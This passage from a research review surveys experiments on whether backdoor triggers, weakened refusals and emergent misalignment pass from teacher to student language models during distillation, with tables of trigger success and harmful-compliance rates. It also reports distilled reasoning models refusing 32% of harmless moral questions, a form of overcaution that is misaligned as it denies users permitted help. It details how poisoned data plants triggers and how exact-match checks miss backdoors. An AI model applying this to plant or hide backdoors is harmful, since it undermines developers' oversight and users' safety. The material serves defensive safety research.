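| Qwen3 1.7B (same size) | 0.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (smaller) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 4B (same size) | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 2B (smaller) | 1.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% | 6.0% |

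Text-only distillation on everyday questions left refusal rates at 0% to 3%, about the same as before distillation. Text-only distillation on number sequences had no greater effect, with rates of 0% to 2%. Logit distillation on everyday questions raised the rates to between 19% and 85.5%, and few of those refusals occurred without the trigger. The starting models almost never refused the same prompts, so the trigger words don't cause refusals by themselves, unlike some of the triggers in the classifier experiments.

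In both families, the smaller students inherited less than the same-size ones. The cause may be compression or the starting weights, which only the same-size students shared with their teacher.

Mansurov and colleagues at first counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained the exact sentence they had taught the teacher. Every student scored 0% by that measure, including the one reported above at 85.5%, because the students refused in their own words. A developer who searched the students' output for the teacher's exact wording would therefore have missed the backdoor. The reported figures come from a language model that judged whether each reply was a refusal, and it agreed with human judgements on 98% of 50 sampled replies.

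### Rare triggers that did transfer

The other three triggers were "BadMagic" and two arbitrary five-digit numbers. After text-only distillation on everyday questions, students refused at most 2.5% of the prompts that contained them. After logit distillation on the same questions, the refusal rate was 6.5% to 17% in the Qwen students, 17% to 27% in the smaller Gemma student and 41.5% to 46% in the larger one. For one of the five-digit triggers, the larger Gemma student refused 35% of prompts even after logit distillation on number sequences.

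These results conflict with the earlier finding that rare triggers don't transfer. Mansurov and colleagues say that De Muri and colleagues used text-only distillation in the experiments where transfer failed. That would resolve the conflict, but those experiments used logits. So when students were trained on the teacher's probabilities, rare triggers didn't transfer in Llama 2 but did in Gemma and, more weakly, in Qwen.

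Part of the explanation may be that these teachers also behaved abnormally on prompts without a trigger. They refused 2% to 5.5% of such prompts and gave the planted refusal sentence an average log-probability per token of −0.27 (Qwen) and −0.49 (Gemma). The untouched models gave it −4.95 and −3.20, even with the trigger present. A student matching the teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts would therefore learn that a refusal is a likely reply.

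This doesn't explain why the student mostly refused when a prompt contained "BadMagic". It may have learned to refuse prompts that look wrong, as a sentence with a nonsense word in the middle does. Some of the replies fit this idea. One student refused to write a database query because "BadMagic" was not valid syntax, and another suggested that 19152 might be a mistyped year. In the larger Qwen student, such explanations appeared in 14 of the 60 refusals that the three rare triggers produced. If this is what the students learned, other nonsense words would set off refusals just as the attacker's trigger does. Mansurov and colleagues tested only the planted triggers, so their results cannot show whether the students learned to respond to those triggers specifically or to odd-looking prompts in general.

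### Benchmark knowledge as a comparison

The same study tested whether a broader trait would transfer more easily than a backdoor by training other teachers on the questions from two science tests. On average, the broader trait did transfer more easily, with all four combinations of data and method. Students gained 1.9 to 4.8 percentage points on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 1.9 to 3.2 points on ARC-Challenge.

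The evidence is uneven, however. The GPQA test had 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point. When trained on number sequences, the smaller Qwen student gained only two or three questions more from the test-trained teacher than from a clean one. When it was trained on responses to everyday questions, the difference was eight to ten test questions. The evidence from ARC-Challenge is stronger, as the same student gained 3.5 to 8.9 points more from the test-trained teacher than from the clean one. The Gemma students hardly changed on ARC-Challenge, but their teacher had not improved on it either, so it had nothing new to pass on. Most of these figures, like those for the backdoors, come from a single training run.

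The contrast still fits the coverage argument. It also means that if a student learns a teacher's useful skills, a developer cannot conclude that it has learned the backdoor too. If a test fails to activate the backdoor, the student may still have learned other hidden behavior from the teacher.

### Students whose own data contains the trigger

In the experiments so far, students rarely or never saw the complete trigger during distillation. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, studied students that do see it. This could happen if an attacker planted prompts containing the trigger on a website from which the developer collects data. The researchers trained teachers to refuse ordinary instructions containing the string "tq". They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which (5%) contained the string. They used Qwen2.5, Llama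 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, and trained three teachers for each combination of model family and trigger position.

They also tested whether the model responded to "tq" in particular. Each test instruction came with "tq", with one of six other two-letter strings such as "zx" or "qv", and with nothing added. Selectivity is the refusal rate with the trigger minus the average refusal rate with the six control strings:

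S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅ + C₆) / 6

A is the refusal rate with "tq", and C₁ to C₆ are the refusal rates with the control strings. A selectivity of 1 means the model always refuses on the trigger and never on the controls. A selectivity of 0 means it treats the trigger like the controls.

For Qwen teachers trained with "tq" at a random place in the instruction, A was 96% and the controls averaged 51%, a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused 16% of the time with "tq" and 19% with the controls, a selectivity of −0.03, so they did not distinguish the trigger from other strings. Without the controls, the students would have seemed to have a faint backdoor, because they refused only 12% of instructions with nothing added.

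Sumit and colleagues also trained control students on the same 3,000 prompts without a teacher. These students learned from human-written answers and, on the 150 triggered prompts, from the fixed refusal. The table gives the average selectivity over three runs.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Control student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
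| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, at the end | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

When the trigger was at a random position, all nine students were less selective than their teachers. The Qwen students mostly failed to acquire the backdoor, while the Gemma students acquired a broader one. The Gemma students refused 79% of the time with "tq" and 26% of the time with the controls, compared with 14% with the controls for their teachers. A fall in selectivity can therefore mean either that the student is safer or that more inputs set off the unwanted behaviour.

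When the trigger came at the end, all the Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers. The Qwen teachers refused 99% of the time after both "tq" and the two-letter control strings. Their students refused 95% of the time after "tq" but only 44% after the controls. The teachers barely made this distinction, so the students must have learned it mainly from the training data, where only "tq" came with a refusal.

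With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma control students learned the backdoor from the 150 examples almost as well as students with a backdoored teacher, refusing 87% to 93% of prompts with "tq". *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that image classifiers can also acquire a backdoor when distilled from a clean teacher on poisoned images. In these cases, checking only the teacher would not protect the developer.

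The teacher mattered more when the task was harder. Gemma students needed a teacher to learn a trigger whose position varied, perhaps because 150 examples in 150 different contexts give a less consistent signal. The Qwen student, the smallest at 0.5 billion parameters, needed a teacher even when the trigger was always at the end. Without one, it refused about 10% of triggered prompts. Training on the teacher's text raised this to 62%, and adding the teacher's probabilities raised it to 95%.

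The 62% figure shows that text-only distillation can produce a backdoor when triggered prompts are in the data. The reason is not obvious, because the text-only and control students saw the same refusal on the same 150 prompts and differed only in the answers they saw for the other 2,850. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a related model's text is easier to learn than human text, which leaves a small student more capacity for the 150 unusual examples. They did not test this, for instance by having a model rewrite the human answers in its own style.

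A developer could also miss the backdoor by testing the trigger in the wrong place. The three Gemma teachers trained with "tq" at the end also refused in 44%, 84% and 89% of cases when it appeared inside the instruction. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of the time with the string inside, but 85% to 88% with it at the end. The control students behaved similarly, so the position where the backdoor worked came from the data, not the teacher.

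When the researchers removed all triggered prompts from the distillation data, selectivity fell to within 0.004 of zero in every family. In the Qwen students with the trigger at the end, 60 triggered prompts had almost no effect, 150 produced the backdoor, and 300 made it only slightly stronger. But the researchers counted only replies that began with the exact refusal they had taught the teacher. Similarly strict matching hid every inherited backdoor in Mansurov and colleagues' work. The refusal used here, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", is more common, so students may be more likely to repeat it, but the near-zero result does not rule out refusals worded differently.

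### How much of the trigger the student sees

The three sets of experiments are easier to compare by how much of the trigger the student's prompts contained. The figures below are trigger success rates, and the jailbreak rates partly reflect a general loss of refusals.

| Trigger in the student's prompts | Text-only distillation | Logit distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Mansurov and colleagues: 0% to 2.5% | De Muri and colleagues: 1% to 6%; Mansurov and colleagues: 6.5% to 46%; Sumit and colleagues: under 3% |
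| Its words, separately | Mansurov and colleagues: 0% to 3% | De Muri and colleagues: 21% to 63% for jailbreaks and 50% to 69% for French; Mansurov and colleagues: 19% to 85.5% |
| The complete trigger | Sumit and colleagues: 27% to 62% | Sumit and colleagues: 16% to 97% |

Text-only distillation on prompts without the complete trigger transferred almost none of the backdoor, whichever words the trigger used. This comes from one study with four students and a few thousand prompts. A much larger dataset would contain more of the teacher's rare lapses, and students that started from the same weights as their teacher have acquired a backdoor from millions of sampled number sequences. In logit distillation, exposure to the trigger's separate words seems to be enough to transfer the backdoor. The results for rare triggers conflict, and testing the Gemma students on other nonsense strings would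 help explain why.

All the students were small, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the largest teacher had 8 billion. The planted behaviours were also simple: refusing, answering a harmful request or switching to French. A judge can recognise each of these in a single reply, whereas a backdoor that inserted subtle errors into code would be harder to detect and might transfer differently.

The researchers also knew things that a developer or an attacker usually would not. They knew the trigger, so they could measure a backdoor that a developer would first have to discover. In the jailbreak experiments with common trigger words, the attacker usually knew which public dataset the developer would use, and the backdoor was much weaker when the attacker guessed the wrong one. The chat-model students all trained on fixed text, most of it written by the teacher. On-policy distillation would use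 the teacher's probabilities on the student's own replies, and these experiments did not test whether that would transfer more or less of a backdoor.

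## Experiments with safe teachers: refusals that weaken during distillation

Distilled students can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when nobody has planted anything in the teacher. Several experiments study this directly, using students and teachers that have both had safety training. It is hard to tell how much of the change comes from distillation, because training a chat model on harmless text without a teacher can also weaken its refusals.

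### Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this loss in two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. They fine-tuned copies of each on either the Alpaca or the Dolly instructions for one pass through the data. They then gave the models 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5. The rates before fine-tuning vary slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

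| Model | Alpaca, before | Alpaca, after | Dolly, before | Dolly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers, so training on them is in effect text-only distillation. Alpaca did somewhat more damage than Dolly, whose answers were written by people, but it is also more than three times as large and contains different questions, so the gap may have nothing to do with who wrote the answers. The Dolly results show that refusals can weaken substantially without a teacher model.

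*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that three chat models complied with more harmful requests after training on answers to harmless requests they had tended to refuse. This happened only when the training answers differed enough from the model's own response and the model could not close the gap by learning a superficial feature of the examples. Distillation could supply such examples by accident. If the teacher explains how to kill a frozen computer process and a cautious student would have refused, the student learns to answer a request that sounds dangerous.

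### Distillation on harmless instructions

Budathoki and colleagues made the most direct comparison of distillation with ordinary fine-tuning, using three pairs of chat models. They distilled Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B into Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5 7B into Qwen2.5 3B. The students trained on about 11,400 examples from Dolly, and half of the loss came from the teacher's probabilities.

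The researchers also presented the examples in two formats. The chat format includes the markers for each speaker's turn, while the plain format replaces them with ordinary headings for the instruction and the response. They used both formats to fine-tune control students without a teacher, and tested every model in the chat format. The table gives harmful compliance rates on two of their four safety benchmarks.

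| Student and benchmark | Before | Distilled, chat | Fine-tuned, chat | Distilled, plain | Fine-tuned, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 30.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 17.8% or 28.7% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 19.6% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.0% | 41.7% | 34.9% | 35.2% |
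| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 17.8% |

One cell has two figures because Budathoki and colleagues report both for the same model. On the other two benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, distillation in the chat format raised harmful compliance by 1.5 to 8.3 points.

In the chat format, distillation and fine-tuning without a teacher both made every student less safe on both benchmarks in the table. Averaged over the six rows, distillation added 15.5 points and fine-tuning 11.8. Most of the difference comes from Llama on HarmBench, and without that row the averages are 13.1 and 12.1. The teacher also added little to the students' usefulness, since distilled and fine-tuned students had almost the same average scores on four tests that compare a model's answers with reference answers.

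Even the Llama result depends on the choice of loss. With reverse KL instead of forward KL, the distilled Llama student answered 26.6% of HarmBench requests after training in the chat format and 12.6% after training in the plain format, close to the 22.5% and 12.2% that fine-tuning produced. The clearest evidence that a teacher made things worse therefore comes from one student, one benchmark and one form of the loss.

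It is also unclear how safe the teachers were. Budathoki and colleagues describe them as released chat models, but an appendix labels them as fine-tuned. The Llama teacher's usefulness score of 30.4 is also closer to that of a copy fine-tuned on Dolly (30.3) than to that of the released model (20.2). In the chat format, such fine-tuning raised the larger Gemma model's compliance on SORRY-Bench from 12% to 46%. If the fine-tuned Gemma copy was the teacher, the student's 51% is close to its teacher's rate, and the experiment doesn't show a safe teacher producing an unsafe student. Fine-tuning doesn't explain the Llama result on HarmBench, where a copy of the larger model fine-tuned in the same way answered only 16% of requests and the student answered 40%.

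### Whether the chat format is to blame

Distillation in the plain format did less damage. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the loss. To test this, they distilled the Llama and Gemma students again, with the teacher reading the examples in one format and the student in the other. The table shows each student's harmful compliance rates on the benchmark where it had lost the most.

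| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Plain | Plain | 19.2% | 29.8% |
| Plain | Chat | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Chat | Plain | 18.3% | 13.4% |
| Chat | Chat | 51.4% | 39.8% |

Budathoki and colleagues point out that using the chat format only for the student did slightly more harm than using it only for the teacher, but the difference is at most 2 points on either benchmark, and neither mismatched combination moved far from the starting model. For Gemma, switching only the student from plain to chat lowered the rate by 0.9 points, and switching only the teacher lowered it by 2.3. If these effects simply added up, switching both would have given a rate of about 16%, but the actual rate was 51%. The student's format therefore matters a great deal when the teacher uses the chat format and hardly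 at all when the teacher uses the plain one. For Llama on HarmBench, whether the two formats match matters more than which format they are.

The mismatched results are also puzzling because, in every combination, half of the loss still trains the student on Dolly's answers in the student's own format. For Gemma in the chat format, ordinary fine-tuning on those answers raised harmful compliance to 53%. The rate stayed at 18% when a plain-format teacher supplied the other half of the loss, so the teacher's probabilities seem to have counteracted the fine-tuning. They may have protected the student's refusals or stopped it from learning much. Usefulness scores would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report them only for students whose format matched the teacher's.

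Training in the plain format also protects less than the first table suggests, because those students were trained in one format and tested in another. When tested in the plain format, the students distilled in that format answered 41% to 58% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 20% to 45% for the starting models. So distillation had weakened these students' refusals, mainly in the format they had trained on. A company that lets users reach its model only through a chat interface might still benefit from training in the plain format, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can choose the format.

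Mixing the formats was a poor compromise. When half of the examples were in the chat format, the Gemma student gained nearly all of the usefulness that an all-chat format added, but it already complied with 39% of the requests in SORRY-Bench.

### Changes in the refusal direction

To see what had changed inside the students, Budathoki and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each student's refusal direction and that of its starting model. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers also measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lay along each student's own refusal direction.

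| Student | Similarity after chat | Similarity after plain | Change in separation after chat | Change in separation after plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.53 | 0.99 | −52% | −4% |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.99 | −30% | −7% |
| Llama | 0.75 | 0.97 | −9% | +2% |

The format that did more damage also moved the direction more, but across families the size of the shift poorly predicts the loss of refusals. Gemma's and Qwen's directions moved equally far, yet compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points in Gemma and by 5 in Qwen. Llama's direction moved least, yet its compliance on HarmBench more than tripled. The researchers also took these measurements in the chat format, where the students distilled in the plain format had kept most of their refusals, so similarities near 0.99 don't rule out changes in those students.

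A small experiment with 40 harmful requests gives some evidence that the direction still affects behaviour. Removing it from the students distilled in the chat format raised harmful compliance from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen, so these students had kept some of the mechanism. In Llama the rate fell, but the judge counted nine repetitive or irrelevant replies as safe. Adding the starting model's direction to the students distilled in the plain format made all three refuse more. The researchers didn't try this on the students distilled in the chat format, which had lost the most. They also didn't measure the direction after ordinary fine-tuning, so the shift may not be specific to distillation.

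### Learning from a safe teacher's refusals

Dolly contains few prompts that call for a refusal. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that adding harmful requests to the distillation data, so that students could copy the teacher's refusals, could make the students less safe. They sent about 28,000 unsafe or sensitive prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, a closed OpenAI model, and trained three open chat models on its replies. They tested the students on 3,150 harmful prompts from another dataset, also in ten languages. The teacher answered only 3.1% of the test prompts.

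The students' harmful compliance rates rose, as the middle column of the table shows. The last column comes from a later experiment in which the students trained only on the teacher's simplest refusals.

| Student | Before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

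Gemma's increase of 16.6 points is far too large to be chance. Its rate averaged 19.7% over five training runs, and training all of its weights, rather than a small set of added ones, gave 19.8%. Llama's increase was not statistically significant over repeated runs, although the model gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies. Qwen's increase was small but consistent. Some of it may reflect better language skills, because 87% of Qwen's Swahili replies were irrelevant or incoherent before training. That share fell by about ten points, and harmful Swahili replies rose by a similar amount. Size does not explain the pattern, since a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters also became less safe, with its rate rising from 4.8% to 11.6%.

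Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weakening to what they call boundary refusals. Unlike a simple refusal, in which the model directly declines to help, a boundary refusal discusses the sensitive subject in some depth or resembles a harmful answer in form, for example by giving a list, while remaining safe. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and employment, then explained that such policies cannot be separated from a genocidal ideology. After distillation, the Gemma student answered the same question by condemning Hitler, then listing ideas of his that had appealed to Germans, including antisemitism. It had learned to discuss the subject at length but showed less judgement than o1-mini about what to include.

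A language model labelled 57% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals, 33% as boundary refusals and 10% as neither. Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training and roughly halved Gemma's final rate. But the filter also removed the roughly 2,700 replies labelled as neither, a category that includes harmful answers. Those replies could have caused some of the damage, so the improvement is not clear evidence that boundary refusals weaken safety. Removing each group separately would show how much each contributed.

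The researchers also suggest that the students forgot earlier training. In support of this, the students' scores on a set of school maths problems fell by 5 to 8 points. However, the scores fell about as much after training on simple refusals, which made two of the students safer. General forgetting therefore cannot be the main reason that safety got worse in one case and better in the other, and the content of the replies must matter too.

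Training on short refusals could also teach the student to decline harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues did not test for this, so some of the improvement could come from students that had become too cautious to be useful.

### Whether student and teacher fall to the same jailbreaks

A student that keeps its refusals could still come to share its teacher's weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) examined 20 open models and 33 jailbreaks and found that a jailbreak was more likely to work on two models if they represented harmless prompts in similar ways. To test whether this similarity causes the shared vulnerability, the researchers used distillation to make models more similar. They trained three students on their teachers' answers to the 52,000 harmless instructions in Alpaca: a Qwen model learned from a Llama model, a Llama model from a Qwen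 model, and another Qwen model from a Gemma model. They also trained each student on about 5,000 of its own refusals so that it would keep refusing.

In all three pairs, the student's internal representations became more like the teacher's, mostly early in training. After distillation, jailbreaks that worked well on the student were also more likely to succeed on the teacher. This is surprising for text-only distillation between model families, where hidden preferences carried by number sequences barely transfer. The coverage argument may explain the difference. How a model represents ordinary language affects nearly every answer it writes, so 52,000 answers contain a lot of evidence about those representations.

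The experiment shows that the two models' weaknesses overlap more after distillation, as measured by how well jailbreaks chosen for the student work on the teacher. This doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the student inherits the teacher's vulnerabilities, because the overlap could grow without the student becoming vulnerable to more jailbreaks than before. A test of inheritance would take jailbreaks that at first worked only on the teacher and check whether they begin to work on the student. It would also help to know whether the student's jailbreaks improved more against its own teacher than against other chat models, since training on any model's answers might make a student more like chat models in general.

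Distillation within a family, such as from a larger Llama model to a smaller one, hardly changed how similar the two models were. The researchers suggest that such models are already similar because they share training data or because the smaller one was already distilled. If so, a small model may share many of the larger one's weaknesses before anyone distils it further.

### Losses specific to distillation

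Few studies include the control that would separate the teacher's effect from that of the training data. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a Llama 3 model on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron, a medical model. The student's rate of unsafe replies to harmful medical requests rose from 46% to 86%, while the teacher's rate was 66%. Copying the teacher's level of safety therefore cannot explain the whole increase, but fine-tuning on medical text might. Jahan and Sun did not train a student on answers written by people to test this, and their hand-written safety test had only 50 prompts.

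The type of distillation may also matter. Zhang and colleagues describe an anonymous conference submission that found safety losses from both text-only and logit distillation, with considerably larger losses from logit distillation. That would fit the Llama result on HarmBench, where adding the teacher's probabilities reduced safety more than fine-tuning alone, but not the Qwen result, where adding them made almost no difference.

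Distillation can also make a model refuse more. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) with models that learned to reason through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. On some prompts, the distilled models' toxicity stayed closer to that of ordinary chat models than the other models' did. But the distilled models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary chat models.

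The clearest case of a loss of safety specific to distillation comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), which used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt included a harmless phrase, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the phrase. After each update, the student became the next teacher. The training prompts were 20 harmful requests, all of which the original model had refused or answered safely.

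After many rounds of training on the teacher's text, with "Excellent" as the phrase, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 97% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 26% to 94% in a Phi-4 model of the same size. These figures are peaks, taken from the point in training where each model's combined harm score on two benchmarks was highest. The phrases had not made the original models more compliant, so it is unclear what started the drift. Compliance did not rise when the researchers kept the teacher fixed or fine-tuned the model on its first safe answers without a teacher, so the loss of refusals depends on the teacher changing along with the student.

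Harmless prompts could also weaken refusals. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues searched for harmless prompts likely to do this, the Qwen model reached 83%, although randomly chosen ones had no such effect. A company that repeatedly trains a model on its own outputs might create this loop, but one that distils a small model once from a fixed teacher would not. In the Qwen3 family, the effect was worse in larger models.

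On-policy distillation from a fixed teacher can have the opposite effect if the training signal reflects the teacher's safety. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, the teacher, a small model with safety built into its original training, scored the student's own replies to safety-related prompts. When the researchers later fine-tuned the student on maths problems, its harmful compliance rate rose by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 points for a similar model with only conventional safety training.

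## Experiments with unsafe teachers and harmless text: refusals and misaligned answers

A developer who suspects that a teacher is unsafe might try to protect the student by training it only on the teacher's harmless output. Several experiments test this precaution. Researchers deliberately make a teacher unsafe, then train a student only on its harmless-looking output, such as lists of numbers or sensible answers to everyday questions. They then check whether the student complies with harmful requests or gives misaligned answers, such as dangerous medical advice, to harmless questions. If the coverage argument is right, such broad faults could pass to the student even through this material.

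### Numbers, code and reasoning from misaligned teachers

Cloud and colleagues, who named subliminal learning, tested misalignment as well as a fondness for owls. They fine-tuned teachers to be misaligned and had them write number sequences, computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. According to Brodsky's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, they filtered this data by requiring strict formats, deleting anything that referred to the trait, and reading some examples themselves to confirm that nothing suspicious remained. The misaligned teachers' maths solutions looked correct in content and layout.

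Students trained on the filtered solutions still began to give misaligned answers to open-ended questions. Control students trained on similar data from well-behaved teachers did not, so fine-tuning on maths reasoning alone cannot explain the change. Worked solutions contain enough ordinary language that a filter could miss a subtle cue. But students also picked up traits from number sequences, where a missed cue is a much less plausible explanation.

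The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to a Qwen2.5 model, which is consistent with the shared-starting-point theorem. Cloud told Brodsky that developers therefore need to worry about the effect in only a limited number of settings. That now looks slightly too reassuring, because Tang and colleagues later found weak transfer of preferences between models that shared neither weights nor architecture.

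### Teachers whose refusals weaken by degrees

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's drop in refusals carries over to its student. They used the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They made a teacher unsafe by subtracting a multiple of its refusal direction from the activations in eight middle layers while it generated text. A larger multiple made the teacher answer harmful requests more often.

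At each setting, the teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The unaltered model answered the same prompts to provide data for a control student. The researchers discarded broken or repetitive replies and kept only prompts with usable replies from both models. Every student started as a copy of the unaltered model and trained on text alone. The table shows harmful compliance rates on 100 JailbreakBench requests, as judged by GPT-4.1.

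| Multiple subtracted | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama ratio | Qwen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The transfer ratio compares the student's loss of refusals with the teacher's:

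τ = (S − S₀) / (T − T₀)

S and T are the harmful compliance rates of the student and the altered teacher, and S₀ and T₀ are the rates of the control student and the unaltered teacher. A ratio of 0 means nothing transferred, and a ratio of 1 means the student's rate rose by as many points as the teacher's. For Qwen at the strongest setting, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 54/88, or 0.61. A multiple of 0.05 raised the Qwen teacher's rate by only one point, too little to give a meaningful ratio.

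Llama 2 students kept nearly all their refusals until the teacher answered almost every harmful request. When the teacher answered 45% of harmful requests, its student answered 5%, which is too close to the control student's 2% to count as transfer on a test of 100 requests. When the teacher answered 94%, the student answered 25%. Qwen students lost their refusals more steadily, although the first increase in harmful requests answered, from 6% to 12%, could also be chance.

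Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's safety training resists the teacher's influence up to a threshold. They argue that the mildly altered teachers' text must have carried enough of a signal, because Qwen students changed at the same multiples. But subtracting 0.15 of the refusal direction need not alter two different models equally. A fairer comparison is between teachers that had become about equally unsafe. A gap remains there too, since a Qwen teacher at 59% produced a student at 25%, but its cause is uncertain because only one model of each type was tested.

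The control students lost very few refusals, whereas in earlier work, fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly clearly weakened Llama 2's refusals. This is possibly because the control students trained on answers from a copy of themselves. That would fit the finding in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless examples weaken refusals only when they differ enough from the model's own replies.

This also complicates the main result, because an altered teacher's answers differ more from the student's own than the control answers do. Some of the loss could come from training on unfamiliar text, regardless of any change in the teacher's refusals. Altering the teacher along a random direction of the same size would test this, and Konig and colleagues list that experiment as future work. They also did not check whether the altered teachers' harmless answers had visibly changed. A model that no longer refuses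 may also drop warnings or sound more eager to help, and a student could learn these habits directly from the text.

### Misaligned advice under three forms of distillation

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared text-only, logit and on-policy distillation from the same misaligned teachers. They made each teacher by fine-tuning a chat model on 4,100 bad answers of one kind, such as harmful medical advice or misleading summaries of sports articles. The answers covered three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks in each (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation), giving 12 teachers per chat model. Such training often makes a model misaligned on unrelated questions too, which is called emergent misalignment.

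The students started from the same chat model as the teacher, but without the harmful fine-tuning, and trained on 240 harmless prompts. For text-only and logit distillation, the teacher answered each prompt five times. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment (whether it was safe, truthful and helpful). The researchers kept only answers that scored at least 60 on both. For on-policy distillation, the teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student had chosen.

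The researchers then tested every student on questions from all 12 combinations of subject and task. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded incoherent answers. The table gives the average share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Teacher | Text-only | On-policy | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
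| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

In all three models, on-policy and logit distillation passed on about the same amount of misalignment, and text-only distillation passed on 10 to 13 points less. No student matched its teacher's average, and Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern when they transferred skills and backdoors. But even the text-only students reached more than half of the teacher's rate after training on about 1,200 filtered answers.

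The on-policy result is more surprising than the advantage of logit distillation because the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. Askin and colleagues tested whether the student becomes misaligned because it occasionally writes a bad answer, the teacher scores it highly, and training makes such answers more common. They had the judge delete unacceptable student answers before the student could learn from them. This removed 15% to 20% of the answers but changed the final rates by less than one point. The teacher's scores on acceptable answers must therefore have been enough to make the student misaligned.

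These comparisons lack a control student taught by a clean teacher, but another experiment partly makes up for this. The researchers took Llama and Qwen students that were already misaligned and distilled an aligned teacher into them on the same harmless prompts. With logit distillation, the average rate of misaligned answers across four kinds of question fell from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen. Training on those prompts does not seem to cause misalignment by itself. It also appears easier to restore good behaviour than to remove it, perhaps because the original models had extensive safety training.

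However, the filter was fairly lenient. It would accept a somewhat careless answer that scored 65 for alignment, so part of the transfer may have come through flaws that a stricter reader would notice.

### Who writes the text and who supplies the probabilities

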